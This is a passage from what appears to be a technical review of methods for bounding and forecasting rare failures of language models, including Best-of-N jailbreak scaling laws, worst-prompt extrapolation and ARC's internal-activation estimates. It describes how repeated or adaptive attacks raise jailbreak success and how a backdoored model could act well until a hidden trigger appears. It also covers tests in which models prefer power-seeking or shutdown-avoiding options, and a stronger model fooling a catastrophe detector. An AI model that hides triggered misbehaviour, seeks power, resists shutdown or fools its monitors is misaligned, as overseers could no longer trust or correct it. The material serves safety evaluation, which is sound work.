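*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both bounds by always following the most probable unfinished branch, as in the example above. The bounds hold after every step, so the tester can stop at any time. Otherwise, the program stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance.

They prove that no other order reaches a given tolerance with fewer model runs, where one run gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. A branch is never more probable than the one it grew from, so any method must follow every unfinished branch whose probability is above the tolerance. This order follows only those branches.

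BEAVER reports bounds on the chance that an answer satisfies the property, so we subtract them from 1 to get bounds on the failure probability. If the chance of satisfying the property is between 58% and 91%, the failure probability is between 9% and 42%.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, which checked for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, all with instructions meant to provoke the failure. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that the failure probability was above 10%, and safe if it proved that the probability was 10% or less. The table shows their results for two of the tasks, converted to failure probabilities.

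| Model | Average bounds on the chance of toxic text | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9% to 32% | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68% to 97% | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% to 99.6% | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% to 43% | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
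| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% to 98% | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The BEAVER paper compares its method with a sampler that adds up the exact probabilities of the different answers it draws. BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky for toxic text, with less than a quarter of the model runs. For insecure code it proved only 1.2 times as many, and for email leaks almost the same number, though the sampler needed 13 times as many runs for email leaks. The sampler wastes runs because a repeated answer adds nothing to the sum.

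This comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage because it requires certainty. A tester who accepts a small chance of error could sample answers and count violations. If a prompt's failure probability were 10% or less, two violating answers in a row would happen at most 1% of the time, so two draws can be enough to call a prompt risky. For a safe prompt, 29 clean answers in a row would put the failure probability below 10% with 95% confidence. At 32 tokens each, those 29 answers take 928 model runs, while BEAVER averaged 538 runs for toxic text and 1,139 for insecure code.

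BEAVER's bounds are certain in theory, but they rely on the probabilities that the serving software reports, which vary slightly. Repeating a test with the same settings changed the verdict on three to six of 300 prompts.

Wadhwa and colleagues also built their own version of the steered search and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 200 combinations of prompt and model. It proved 51 of them risky, while BEAVER proved 92. But models fail often on many of these prompts, and the steered search is better suited to very rare failures. With the tolerance of 0.001 used in these tests, BEAVER would normally stop long before it reached a failure with a probability of one in a million.

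### From one prompt to many

A tester can extend the result to many prompts by drawing a random sample from a defined set and counting how many BEAVER proves risky. Wadhwa and colleagues did this with 300 prompts per task. For email leaks, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in the set are risky for each of the five models. Their introduction applies this figure to all three tasks, but their detailed results support only 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic text.

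The lower limit is valid even though many prompts are undecided, because the count treats them as not risky. For the same reason, the true share of risky prompts could be above the interval's upper end. The result also covers only prompts that the researchers designed to make models fail, so it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) averages the bounds across prompts, so the result reflects how risky each prompt is and not only how many are risky. Lumos is a programming language for describing a set of prompts and sampling from it at random. The researchers wrote ten programs that each put random adversarial instructions before a request for a private email address, drew 50 prompts from each program, and ran BEAVER on every prompt. After allowing for sampling error, the average chance of a leak was between 24% and 48% for Qwen3-4B and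 between 10% and 61% for Llama-3.2-3B.

When Chaudhary and colleagues instead drew one answer per prompt, the interval was only 1% to 6% for both models. They explain that their samples used the models' default decoding settings, while BEAVER covered the full range of possible answers. Sampling one answer per prompt gives the right rate on average if the answers come from the distribution that BEAVER examines, so this result doesn't mean that sampling underestimates the risk.

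Conformal methods give an upper bound without exploring a tree, so they work for answers of any length and need no access to the weights. In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) use a guardrail model to score answers to a set of calibration prompts from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). They compute an upper bound on the average score for new prompts of the same kind. If 300 calibration answers all scored zero, the bound would be about 1% with 95% confidence, the same as counting 300 safe answers would give. In their tests, every setting certified for an average risk of 10% stayed below 10%.

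The theorem is worded as a limit on the risk of each new answer, but the proof supports only a limit on the average risk. An average risk of 5% could mean that every prompt has a 5% risk or that one prompt in 20 always fails. The limit also doesn't apply to prompts unlike those in the calibration set, and an attacker can choose such prompts. In the safest system that Kang and colleagues tested, the guardrail both filters the answers and scores them, so any harm it cannot recognise would get past the filter and be missing from the measured risk.

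### Why long answers stay unresolved

BEAVER's tests limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens, because the probability of a long answer is spread over a huge number of wordings. Suppose a model always refuses but has two equally likely tokens at every step. After ten tokens there are 1,024 unfinished answers, each with a probability just under 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop there after 1,023 model runs, without reaching a finished answer. Its bounds would still be 0% and 100%, even though the model never fails.

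Wadhwa and colleagues found something similar when they tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In 301 cases, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's reasoning about a toxic prompt ended in a decision to refuse. BEAVER could prove the answer safe in only one of these cases, because the model could phrase its refusal in so many ways.

A common way to shrink the tree is to keep only the most likely tokens at each step, as Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) do in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. The smaller tree can still reveal risks that a single answer doesn't. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 100 harmful requests that four models all refused under greedy decoding. From the explored tree, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models and 21% for Mistral-7B.

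But small cuts build up over a long answer. If the tester keeps at least a share α of the probability at each step, the tree is guaranteed to cover only

$$\alpha^L$$

of the total after L tokens. With α = 0.99, that is 72% after 32 tokens, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. The loss is often smaller in practice. BEAVER cut only about 2% of the probability on average in its 32-token tests, so most of what it left unresolved was in branches below the tolerance.

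### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

If an answer becomes harmful partway through and nothing the model adds can undo the harm, a single judgement applies to every continuation. A safe beginning doesn't show that the continuations are safe, because the answer could still become harmful later. In a small example that Wadhwa and colleagues work through by hand, judging unfinished answers raises the proven failure probability from 9% to 17% and avoids three of eight model runs.

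BEAVER's results for Qwen3-4B on insecure code show the same pattern. Lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 took 28 times as many model runs. The number of prompts proved risky rose only from 100 to 108, while the number proved safe rose from 24 to 93. The extra runs went mainly into proving prompts safe, because BEAVER had already found most of the risky ones at the looser tolerance.

A tester also has to resolve more probability to prove that a model meets a low failure limit than to prove that it exceeds it. With a limit of 10%, the tester can prove that the model exceeds it by finding violating answers that make up just over 10% of the total probability, but has to show that at least 90% is safe to prove that the model meets it. For a limit of one in a million, the safe share has to be at least 99.9999%, but BEAVER left an average of 15% unresolved in the insecure-code test, even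 at the lowest tolerance.

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) had trouble resolving all the probability even for a tiny model that plans manufacturing steps using 53 tokens. The model got every test case right, but about 1.9% of the probability was still unresolved after they cut the threshold for keeping a token from 0.5% to 0.01%.

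Safety is easier to prove if the model never samples unlikely tokens. When Wadhwa and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.7 and allowed only the most likely tokens, the number of insecure-code prompts left undecided for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and the number proved safe rose from 53 to 189. A developer who controls the decoding settings can therefore certify the system people use. That certificate wouldn't cover an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can change the settings.

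## Forecasting failures over many prompts and attempts

A bound on one prompt's failure probability doesn't cover untested prompts, which are nearly all the prompts a model receives after release. Even a test of 1,000 prompts with no failures gives no direct information about the most dangerous prompt in 100,000. But the failure probabilities of tested prompts often follow a pattern, which Jones and colleagues extrapolate to much larger numbers of prompts.

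### Extending a line from the worst prompts

Researchers measure the failure probability of each prompt in a small test set and rank the prompts from worst to best. If the set has 1,000 prompts, about 1 in 1,000 similar prompts will be at least as likely to fail as the worst one, about 2 in 1,000 at least as likely as the second worst, and so on. The highest failure probability among 100,000 prompts should be close to the level that only one prompt in 100,000 exceeds, so researchers estimate it by extending the ranking to that point.

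The method first converts each failure probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score, and every possible score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can't exceed 100%. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that the logarithm of this share follows a straight line among the highest scores:

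$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores by least squares. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then S(Q(n)) is 1/n, and

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Reversing the first formula turns the score Q(n) back into a failure probability.

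Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000,000, and the worst of 1,000 has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so the score rises by about 0.41 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Two more tenfold increases, to 100,000 prompts, bring the score to −1.41, which is a failure probability of about 1.7%. The same forecast can be made with powers of ten. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so it shrinks in size by a third at each step. It then goes to −2.67 and −1.78, which again gives 1.7%.

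The paper prints the solved formula with log n − b in place of log n + b. This looks like a misprint, because in the example the minus sign would put the worst of 100 prompts at about 99% instead of one in a million.

The choice of score strongly affects the forecast. If the tester drew a straight line through the logarithms of the probabilities, each tenfold increase in prompts would multiply the probability by 100, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 100% instead of 1.7%.

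Jones and colleagues justify their score partly by extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that gives this kind of straight line. They also compare their method to training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power grows. Picking the worst of more and more prompts is also a kind of optimization, so they expect a similar line. Neither argument proves that failure probabilities follow the Gumbel pattern, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

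The tester can also use the line to estimate what fraction of prompts fail more than 10% of the time, by finding the n at which the forecast reaches 10%. In the example, n is about 2.6 million, so roughly one prompt in 2.6 million fails that often. To estimate the chance of at least one failure in a deployment, the tester simulates the deployment, drawing failure probabilities from the measured prompts and, for the rarest prompts, from the line.

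### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic, meant to draw out harmful information. Jones and colleagues then used small samples of these prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the tested prompts instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

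| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Raising the number of tested prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error by about a factor of five. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

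The method also made fewer underestimates, which are the more dangerous kind of error. It underestimated the risk from the worst prompt in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline.

In these tests, a failure meant giving one fixed sentence of harmful information. A single run of the model gives the exact probability of that sentence, but that excludes other wordings of the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counting those that contained a telltale word. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Some of that improvement probably comes from the way failures were measured. With 100 answers per prompt, the lowest measurable failure rate above zero is 1%, which leaves much less room for a forecast to be wrong by several powers of ten.

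They also tested prompts that weren't attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine, then answered multiple-choice questions under each set. Some of the options involved gaining power or avoiding shutdown. On average, the forecast for the worst instructions was off by 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline. Forecasts matter most when no tested prompt has yet made the model prefer the bad option, and in those cases the advantage was smaller, with errors of 14 and 18 points.

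A line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which prompts are in the test set. If the worst of 1,000 prompts in the earlier example had a failure probability of one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 18% instead of 1.7%. Averaging forecasts from many test sets roughly halved the error in forecasts of the share of dangerous prompts, but a developer with that many test sets could also combine them into one larger set.

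The tests extended the line by at most three powers of ten. Jones and colleagues think it could reach billions of prompts, since that is only a little further on a logarithmic scale. In the example, the line gives 45% for the worst of a billion prompts, but this is six powers of ten beyond the test set, and nobody has checked a forecast that long. When they used the method to choose between two models for writing attack prompts, it tended to overestimate, and more so for longer forecasts.

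### Forecasts for unseen wordings

Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates of the chance of any harmful answer. Their forecast uses F(τ), the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is then

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of the tested prompts fail on more than a tenth of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

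They tested this on the 7,725 rewordings that Grok-3 had written, using a random 30% to forecast the other 70%. The forecasts were close to the measured values at several thresholds. But each request had 25 rewordings, so the 30% almost certainly included some wordings of every request. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of requests already tested, but gives little evidence about new requests. The forecast also covered only about 2.3 times as many prompts as the sample it was based on. To forecast a danger level that no tested prompt reached, a tester would still have to extend the tail, as Jones and colleagues do.

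### Repeated attempts on the same requests

An attacker can also repeat a request many times, usually with small random changes to the wording. Researchers call this a Best-of-N attack, which succeeds if any of the N attempts works. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that repeating any attack on a model that samples its answers can raise the attack's success rate, so a rate after 100 attempts is a different quantity from a rate after one.

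The judge matters even more when there are many attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged requests, the success rate was 100% with a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter judge, and 42% by their own informal reading. They do not establish how many of the extra successes are real and how many are incoherent answers that happened to pass the judge.

Let θ be the chance that one attempt on a given request succeeds. If attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. If θ were 1% for every request, 37% of requests would have no successful attempt after 100 tries, and only 0.004% would have none after 1,000. In practice, θ varies widely between requests. Those with a high θ tend to succeed early and leave those with a low θ, so the share with no success falls much more slowly than it would if θ were the same for all.

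Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$$

The share of requests that survive N attempts, U(N), is the average of (1 − θ)ᴺ over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − θ)ᴺ has the same effect as adding N to β, so the average has an exact formula:

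$$U(N) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C is a constant. For large N, the second ratio is close to N⁻ᵅ, so the unbroken share follows a power law. When α is small, many requests have a success probability near zero, so the unbroken share declines slowly.

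The method, called SABER, estimates α from a small number of attempts per request. It then removes the constant C by starting from the share that survived n attempts:

$$U(N) \approx U(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 30% of requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the unbroken share falls from 70% to 0.7 × 0.1⁰·⁴, or 28%, after 1,000 attempts. The forecast attack success rate is 72%.

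This shortcut's estimate is slightly too high here. A Beta distribution with α = 0.4 gives 30% at 100 attempts only if β is about 70, and the exact formula then gives 66% at 1,000. The power law is accurate only when N is much larger than β. Feng and colleagues usually found β below 2, where the shortcut is accurate to about one percentage point from 20 attempts.

The same formula gives the number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate. To break 95% of the requests in the example, the attacker would need about 73,000 attempts per request if α were 0.4 but about 2,700 if it were 0.8. The formula implies that risk grows slowly when α is small, although Feng and colleagues write at one point that it grows quickly.

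The test of SABER used 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER forecast the attack success rate after 1,000. Its forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points across the 12 combinations. This average matches the paper's detailed results and abstract, although the introduction gives 1.25. A simpler baseline was wrong by an average of 12.04 points because it treated each request's observed success rate as exact. It therefore forecast that a request with no successful attacks in 100 attempts would never have one.

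SABER's largest error was 6 percentage points, for a combination where it forecast that 83% of requests would break and 89% did. With only 40 requests, its average error was 2.9 percentage points.

However, an error of a few percentage points can be large when nearly every request breaks. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, SABER forecast 96.4% and the true rate was 98.7%. The error is only 2.3 points, but SABER predicted almost three times as many unbroken requests as there actually were. That is a substantial error for a developer who wants to know which requests will hold out.

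The ranking of attacks also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters were less successful than a trained attack model at first, but more successful by the 15th attempt.

### Whether the power law holds

Forecasts over more prompts depend on the prompts most likely to cause a failure, while forecasts over more attempts depend on the requests least likely to cause one, because the others have already done so. A test of 100 attempts gives little information about those requests, so different curves can fit the same results and give different forecasts.

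Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that no fixed power law exists. Biroli borrows a model from the physics of glasses, in which particles stay trapped until a random jolt carries them over a barrier. Here the trap is the model's safe behaviour. Each request has its own barrier, each random change to the request adds another of random height, and the chance of a harmful answer falls exponentially as the total height rises. When each changed request gets one answer, the forecast depends mainly on the average barrier for each request,

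$$E = -\log\theta$$

which roughly follows a bell curve across requests. This leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. The exponent therefore keeps rising as the attack goes on, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N.

In tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli fitted the trap model to results from up to 100 random changes per request, then ran a separate attack with 10,000. Beyond the fitted range, the trap model's forecasts of the unbroken share were wrong by a factor of about 1.2 for both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a version with 7 billion parameters. The Beta law's forecasts were wrong by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9, respectively.

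Other researchers had reported that the power law suddenly changes to an exponential decline. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests. Once only the hardest request is left, the curve shows that request's success rate. A larger set of requests delays the change.

These results are the best available evidence about 10,000 attempts, but the setting favoured the attacker. Biroli added noise directly to the model's internal representation of each request, which requires access to its weights, and made the noise strong enough that a typical attempt succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. On the smaller model, the two laws were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. After that, fewer than one request in 1,000 remained unbroken, so an error of a factor of two hardly changes the attack success rate. The difference between the laws would matter more for a well-defended model, on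 which many requests remain unbroken.

The main judge was also unreliable. When a person checked blind, only 14% of the answers it had flagged on the smaller model were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. Biroli repeated the analysis with the stricter judge, and again with only the answers that both judges flagged. The trap model's forecasts stayed within a factor of about 1.2, and it also predicted results for requests left out of the fit better than the Beta law did.

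Another possibility is that some requests never break. Neither the Beta law nor the trap model allows this, so both eventually forecast 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests never fails, so the attack success rate levels off at 1 − π:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) = (1-\pi)\left(1 - C\,N^{-\alpha}\right)$$

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed such a share in *Depth, Not Breadth* because many of their 100 requests never succeeded in 100 attempts against a defended model. Even with that share included, the fit failed. On Llama-3.1-8B it gave an attack success rate of 55.3% at 100 attempts, when the measured rate was 67.0%, and it forecast 64.5% at 1,000 attempts, which is below the rate already measured at 100. They explain that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while many others rarely did, and a single Beta curve can't describe both groups.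 This isn't a direct test of SABER, because they used a simpler fitting method and didn't start the forecast from the measured rate. They draw no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts.

The table compares the forecasts for the earlier example. All of them match an attack success rate of 30% at 100 attempts. The trap model row uses the standard deviation of barriers that Biroli measured for the larger Qwen model, 1.76, with the average barrier adjusted to fit the example.

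| Assumption | After 1,000 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with exponent 0.4 | 72% | 89% |
| Exact Beta formula with α = 0.4 | 66% | 86% |
| Trap model | 71% | 95% |
| Power law with exponent 0.4, but 20% of requests never break | 60% | 72% |

The simple power law and the trap model almost agree at 1,000 attempts, so a tester couldn't tell which was right by checking the forecast there. By 10,000 attempts, the power law predicts more than twice as many unbroken requests as the trap model. In the trap model, the exponent rises from about 0.4 between 100 and 1,000 attempts to about 0.8 between 1,000 and 10,000.

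It is even harder to tell whether some requests never break. If an attack on a request has a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts will all fail 99% of the time, so a short test can't distinguish that request from one that never breaks. The answer may also depend on the judge. In Biroli's attack on the smaller Qwen model, the lenient judge flagged at least 90 of the 10,000 answers to every request, but 39 of the 400 requests never broke when both judges had to agree. To forecast results at 10,000 attempts, a tester should therefore report the forecasts from several curves, or run a few requests that many times to see which curve fits.

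### New kinds of prompt and attackers who adapt

All these methods assume that future prompts or attempts resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same source and didn't test what happens when the sources differ. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values describe one set of requests under one attack and one judge, and may change if any of these changes.

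A forecast can be far too low if the test set omits even a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one deployment prompt in 1,000 is of an omitted kind, and the model fails on such prompts 5% of the time. About 100 of them will appear among 100,000 prompts, giving a 99.4% chance of at least one failure, however low the forecast for the familiar prompts. Forecasts over repeated attempts can also be wrong when the kind of prompt changes. Against one defence that Zhang and colleagues tested, 100 attempts succeeded on 3% of requests with one kind of prompt and 67% with another.

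An attacker who learns from each failure also violates the assumption that attempts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Their chance of success can rise during the attack, so predictions from a curve fitted to random attempts could be far too low. Biroli's model applies only when the attacker makes each change independently and in the same way, and excludes attacks that improve a prompt step by step. A tester can still fit a curve to complete runs of an adaptive attack, treating each run as one attempt, but the forecast would cover only that attack.

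The mismatch can also make a forecast too high. Jones and colleagues' misuse prompts all tried to draw out harmful information, so their results overstate the risk from a similar number of ordinary prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest testing on prompts from past conversations or a small trial release, then repeating the forecast as real prompts arrive. Repeating the forecast would reveal gradual changes in how people use a model, but a new attack could still succeed before it affects the forecast.

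## Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

A forecast can only extend a pattern that the tested prompts already show. Some failures may leave no such pattern, because the model behaves perfectly until it receives a trigger that testers can't find or build. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes estimating the chance of such failures from the network's internals, without an example of one.

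*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. This would be a case of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it is being trained or tested. A tester could try to trigger the failure by changing the dates on the newspaper articles the model reads, but a capable model might detect that the rest of the news doesn't fit. Other triggers are even harder to reproduce. ARC's *Competing with sampling* mentions a model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Anyone could check the factors by multiplying them, but a tester would have to factor the number to write the prompt.

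To estimate the chance of failure, a tester needs only a distribution of inputs that includes the trigger somewhere. Hilton suggests randomising the president's name and other details in the articles, so that a tiny share of them would trigger the failure. Sampling would almost never produce such an article, but the network's internals might show how the failure arises. Suppose the model misbehaves only when three internal conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance of failure is one in 10¹⁸. In a similar example, ARC calculates that sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure the chance of failure directly, but only about three million to measure the three rates separately.

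The estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If a single signal, such as the model's conclusion that the year is 2032, triggers all three, the chance of failure is one in a million and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a small version of the problem in which they could check the estimates. They drew random inputs x from a specified distribution D and asked how often a model M, under greedy decoding, would choose a particular target token t next:

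$$P_{x \sim D}\left[M(x) = t\right]$$

The target token stands in for a failure. The model always gives the same answer to the same input, so all the randomness comes from the inputs.

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, including random English words, Spanish words and hexadecimal characters. They sampled each token independently within a distribution. To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so plain sampling would nearly always return zero. The lowest reference values are rough, since a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

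Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the inputs instead of the answers, so they draw inputs that make the target more likely. The simpler method uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the target's logit. It then multiplies that token's original probability by

$$e^{s/T}$$

where s is the estimated rise and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. At a temperature of 1, a token that raises the logit by 2 becomes about seven times as likely, relative to one that has no effect. Because the method treats each position separately, it can miss combinations, such as a target that becomes likely only when the last two tokens match.

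The other method scores the whole input by the target's logit. Like the method of Dorman and colleagues, it accepts or rejects each change by a rule based on the scores, but it changes one token at a time. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from a program for finding jailbreaks, and point out that any attack method can become an estimator in this way if the tester can compute the weights. But both methods return zero if they never find an input that produces the target.

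### Extrapolating from internal activations

Activation extrapolation estimates how likely a failure is without needing to find an input that causes it. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its activations, and calculates how much of that distribution falls where the failure would occur.

A simple version records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input and fits a bell curve to the gaps. If the average gap is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the target has the highest logit only when the gap is five standard deviations below average, which the curve puts at about one in 3.5 million. But a curve can fit the common values well and still be wrong about the extremes. Hilton says the team found this when they modelled the logits with a bell curve.

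Quadratic logit decomposition makes a weaker assumption about the shape of the distribution. A transformer's last step multiplies a vector of internal activations, here 512 numbers, by a matrix to get the logits, so this vector determines the next token. The method records the vector for n random inputs and rescales the vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and equally spread out. It then finds the shortest path from the average vector to the region where the target has the highest logit, and splits each vector into a part a along the direction of that path and a remainder b.

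The method next combines every a with every b, as if the two parts were independent. This gives n² artificial vectors, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \in S\}$$

where S is the set of vectors for which the target wins.

With 1,000 inputs, the smallest nonzero estimate ordinary counting can give is one in 1,000. The method makes a million combinations, so its smallest is one in a million. Suppose the target wins only when both parts are unusually high, and each part is high on 1% of inputs. In a typical sample, ten inputs have a high a and ten others have a high b, but none has both, so counting gives zero. Among the combinations, 10 × 10 = 100 have both parts high, which gives an estimate of one in 10,000. This is correct if the parts are independent.

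For any given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so the program can sort the 1,000 values of a and look up how many fall inside, instead of checking all million combinations. With the full budget of about 65,000 runs, the method covers 4.3 billion combinations.

The benefit also depends on both parts contributing to the failure. For an idealised case where the parts follow bell curves, Wu and Hilton calculate how many samples the method needs for an event with a probability of one in a billion. It needs about 32,000 if the parts matter equally, about 100,000 if one matters twice as much as the other, and about a billion if only one matters, the same as plain sampling.

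### How the methods compared

The table shows each method's typical error as a factor, converted from the average squared errors that Wu and Hilton report. A value of 5 means estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of five.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, whole input | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
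| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Same guess for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |

The last row represents plain sampling, which can't distinguish between such rare targets. Importance sampling did best, quadratic logit decomposition came second, and the bell curve was barely better than a constant guess. The ranking was the same on the paper's main measure, which penalises underestimates more heavily.

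These errors are smaller than a tester would get in practice. Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton fitted a correction to its estimates using the known probabilities of other targets. A tester would have no known probabilities to fit a correction to.

Results also varied between distributions. On Spanish words, quadratic logit decomposition beat the whole-input version of importance sampling for all three models. On hexadecimal characters, it was hardly better than a constant guess for the four-layer model. Many more samples helped only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the main source of error was the assumption that the two parts are independent. Rescaling makes them uncorrelated, but they can still reach extreme values together.

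The test favoured importance sampling because inputs that produced each target existed and could be found using the gradient. So it doesn't show which method would do better when nobody can find the trigger. Wu and Hilton illustrate that case with SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶.

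### Best guesses, proofs and adversarial training

Because these estimates come with no guarantee, they can assume that errors partly cancel. If a calculation adds up 100 errors, each either +1 or −1, a proof has to allow for a total of 100, but a best guess can treat the signs as random, which makes a total of around 10 typical. This could avoid the rapid growth that makes interval bounds useless in deep networks. Gross and colleagues suggested the same change from proof to best guess for the errors their compact proofs couldn't explain.

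But training chooses a network's weights, so it may have made the errors correlated. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an estimator that misses a correlation between two layers. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The second layer recomputes the function and checks that the two results agree, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time and can't capture the function treats the results as independent coin flips, so it estimates a 50% chance that they agree.

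In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train the model on them. They could instead train the model to lower its estimated chance of failure. Wu and Hilton note that with importance sampling the two are essentially the same, because the estimate comes from failing inputs. With activation extrapolation, developers might remove a failure that nobody has ever triggered. However, training could also lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's mistakes, leaving the failure in place. That would be hard to notice, since the method is meant for failures that testers can't produce.

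Any such estimate also needs an exact definition of failure. ARC defines failure with a catastrophe detector, a program that can check any output. ARC assumes that the detector has a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, and that a model can be useful while never setting it off. The default plan is to build the detector from a weaker, trusted AI system that has more time to examine each action and can question the stronger model or run experiments. Such a detector may be too slow to screen every output after release, which is one reason to estimate the risk beforehand.

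The detector doesn't have to be very reliable. If it catches only one catastrophe in 1,000, the probability to be estimated is 1,000 times smaller but still above zero. But if the stronger model can always fool the detector, even a perfect estimator would report no risk. Wu and Hilton add that the definition of catastrophe must be strict enough that a harmless model couldn't meet it by accident on some strange input. The estimator must also follow the calculation through both the model and the detector, which is far harder than predicting one token.

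### The matching sampling principle

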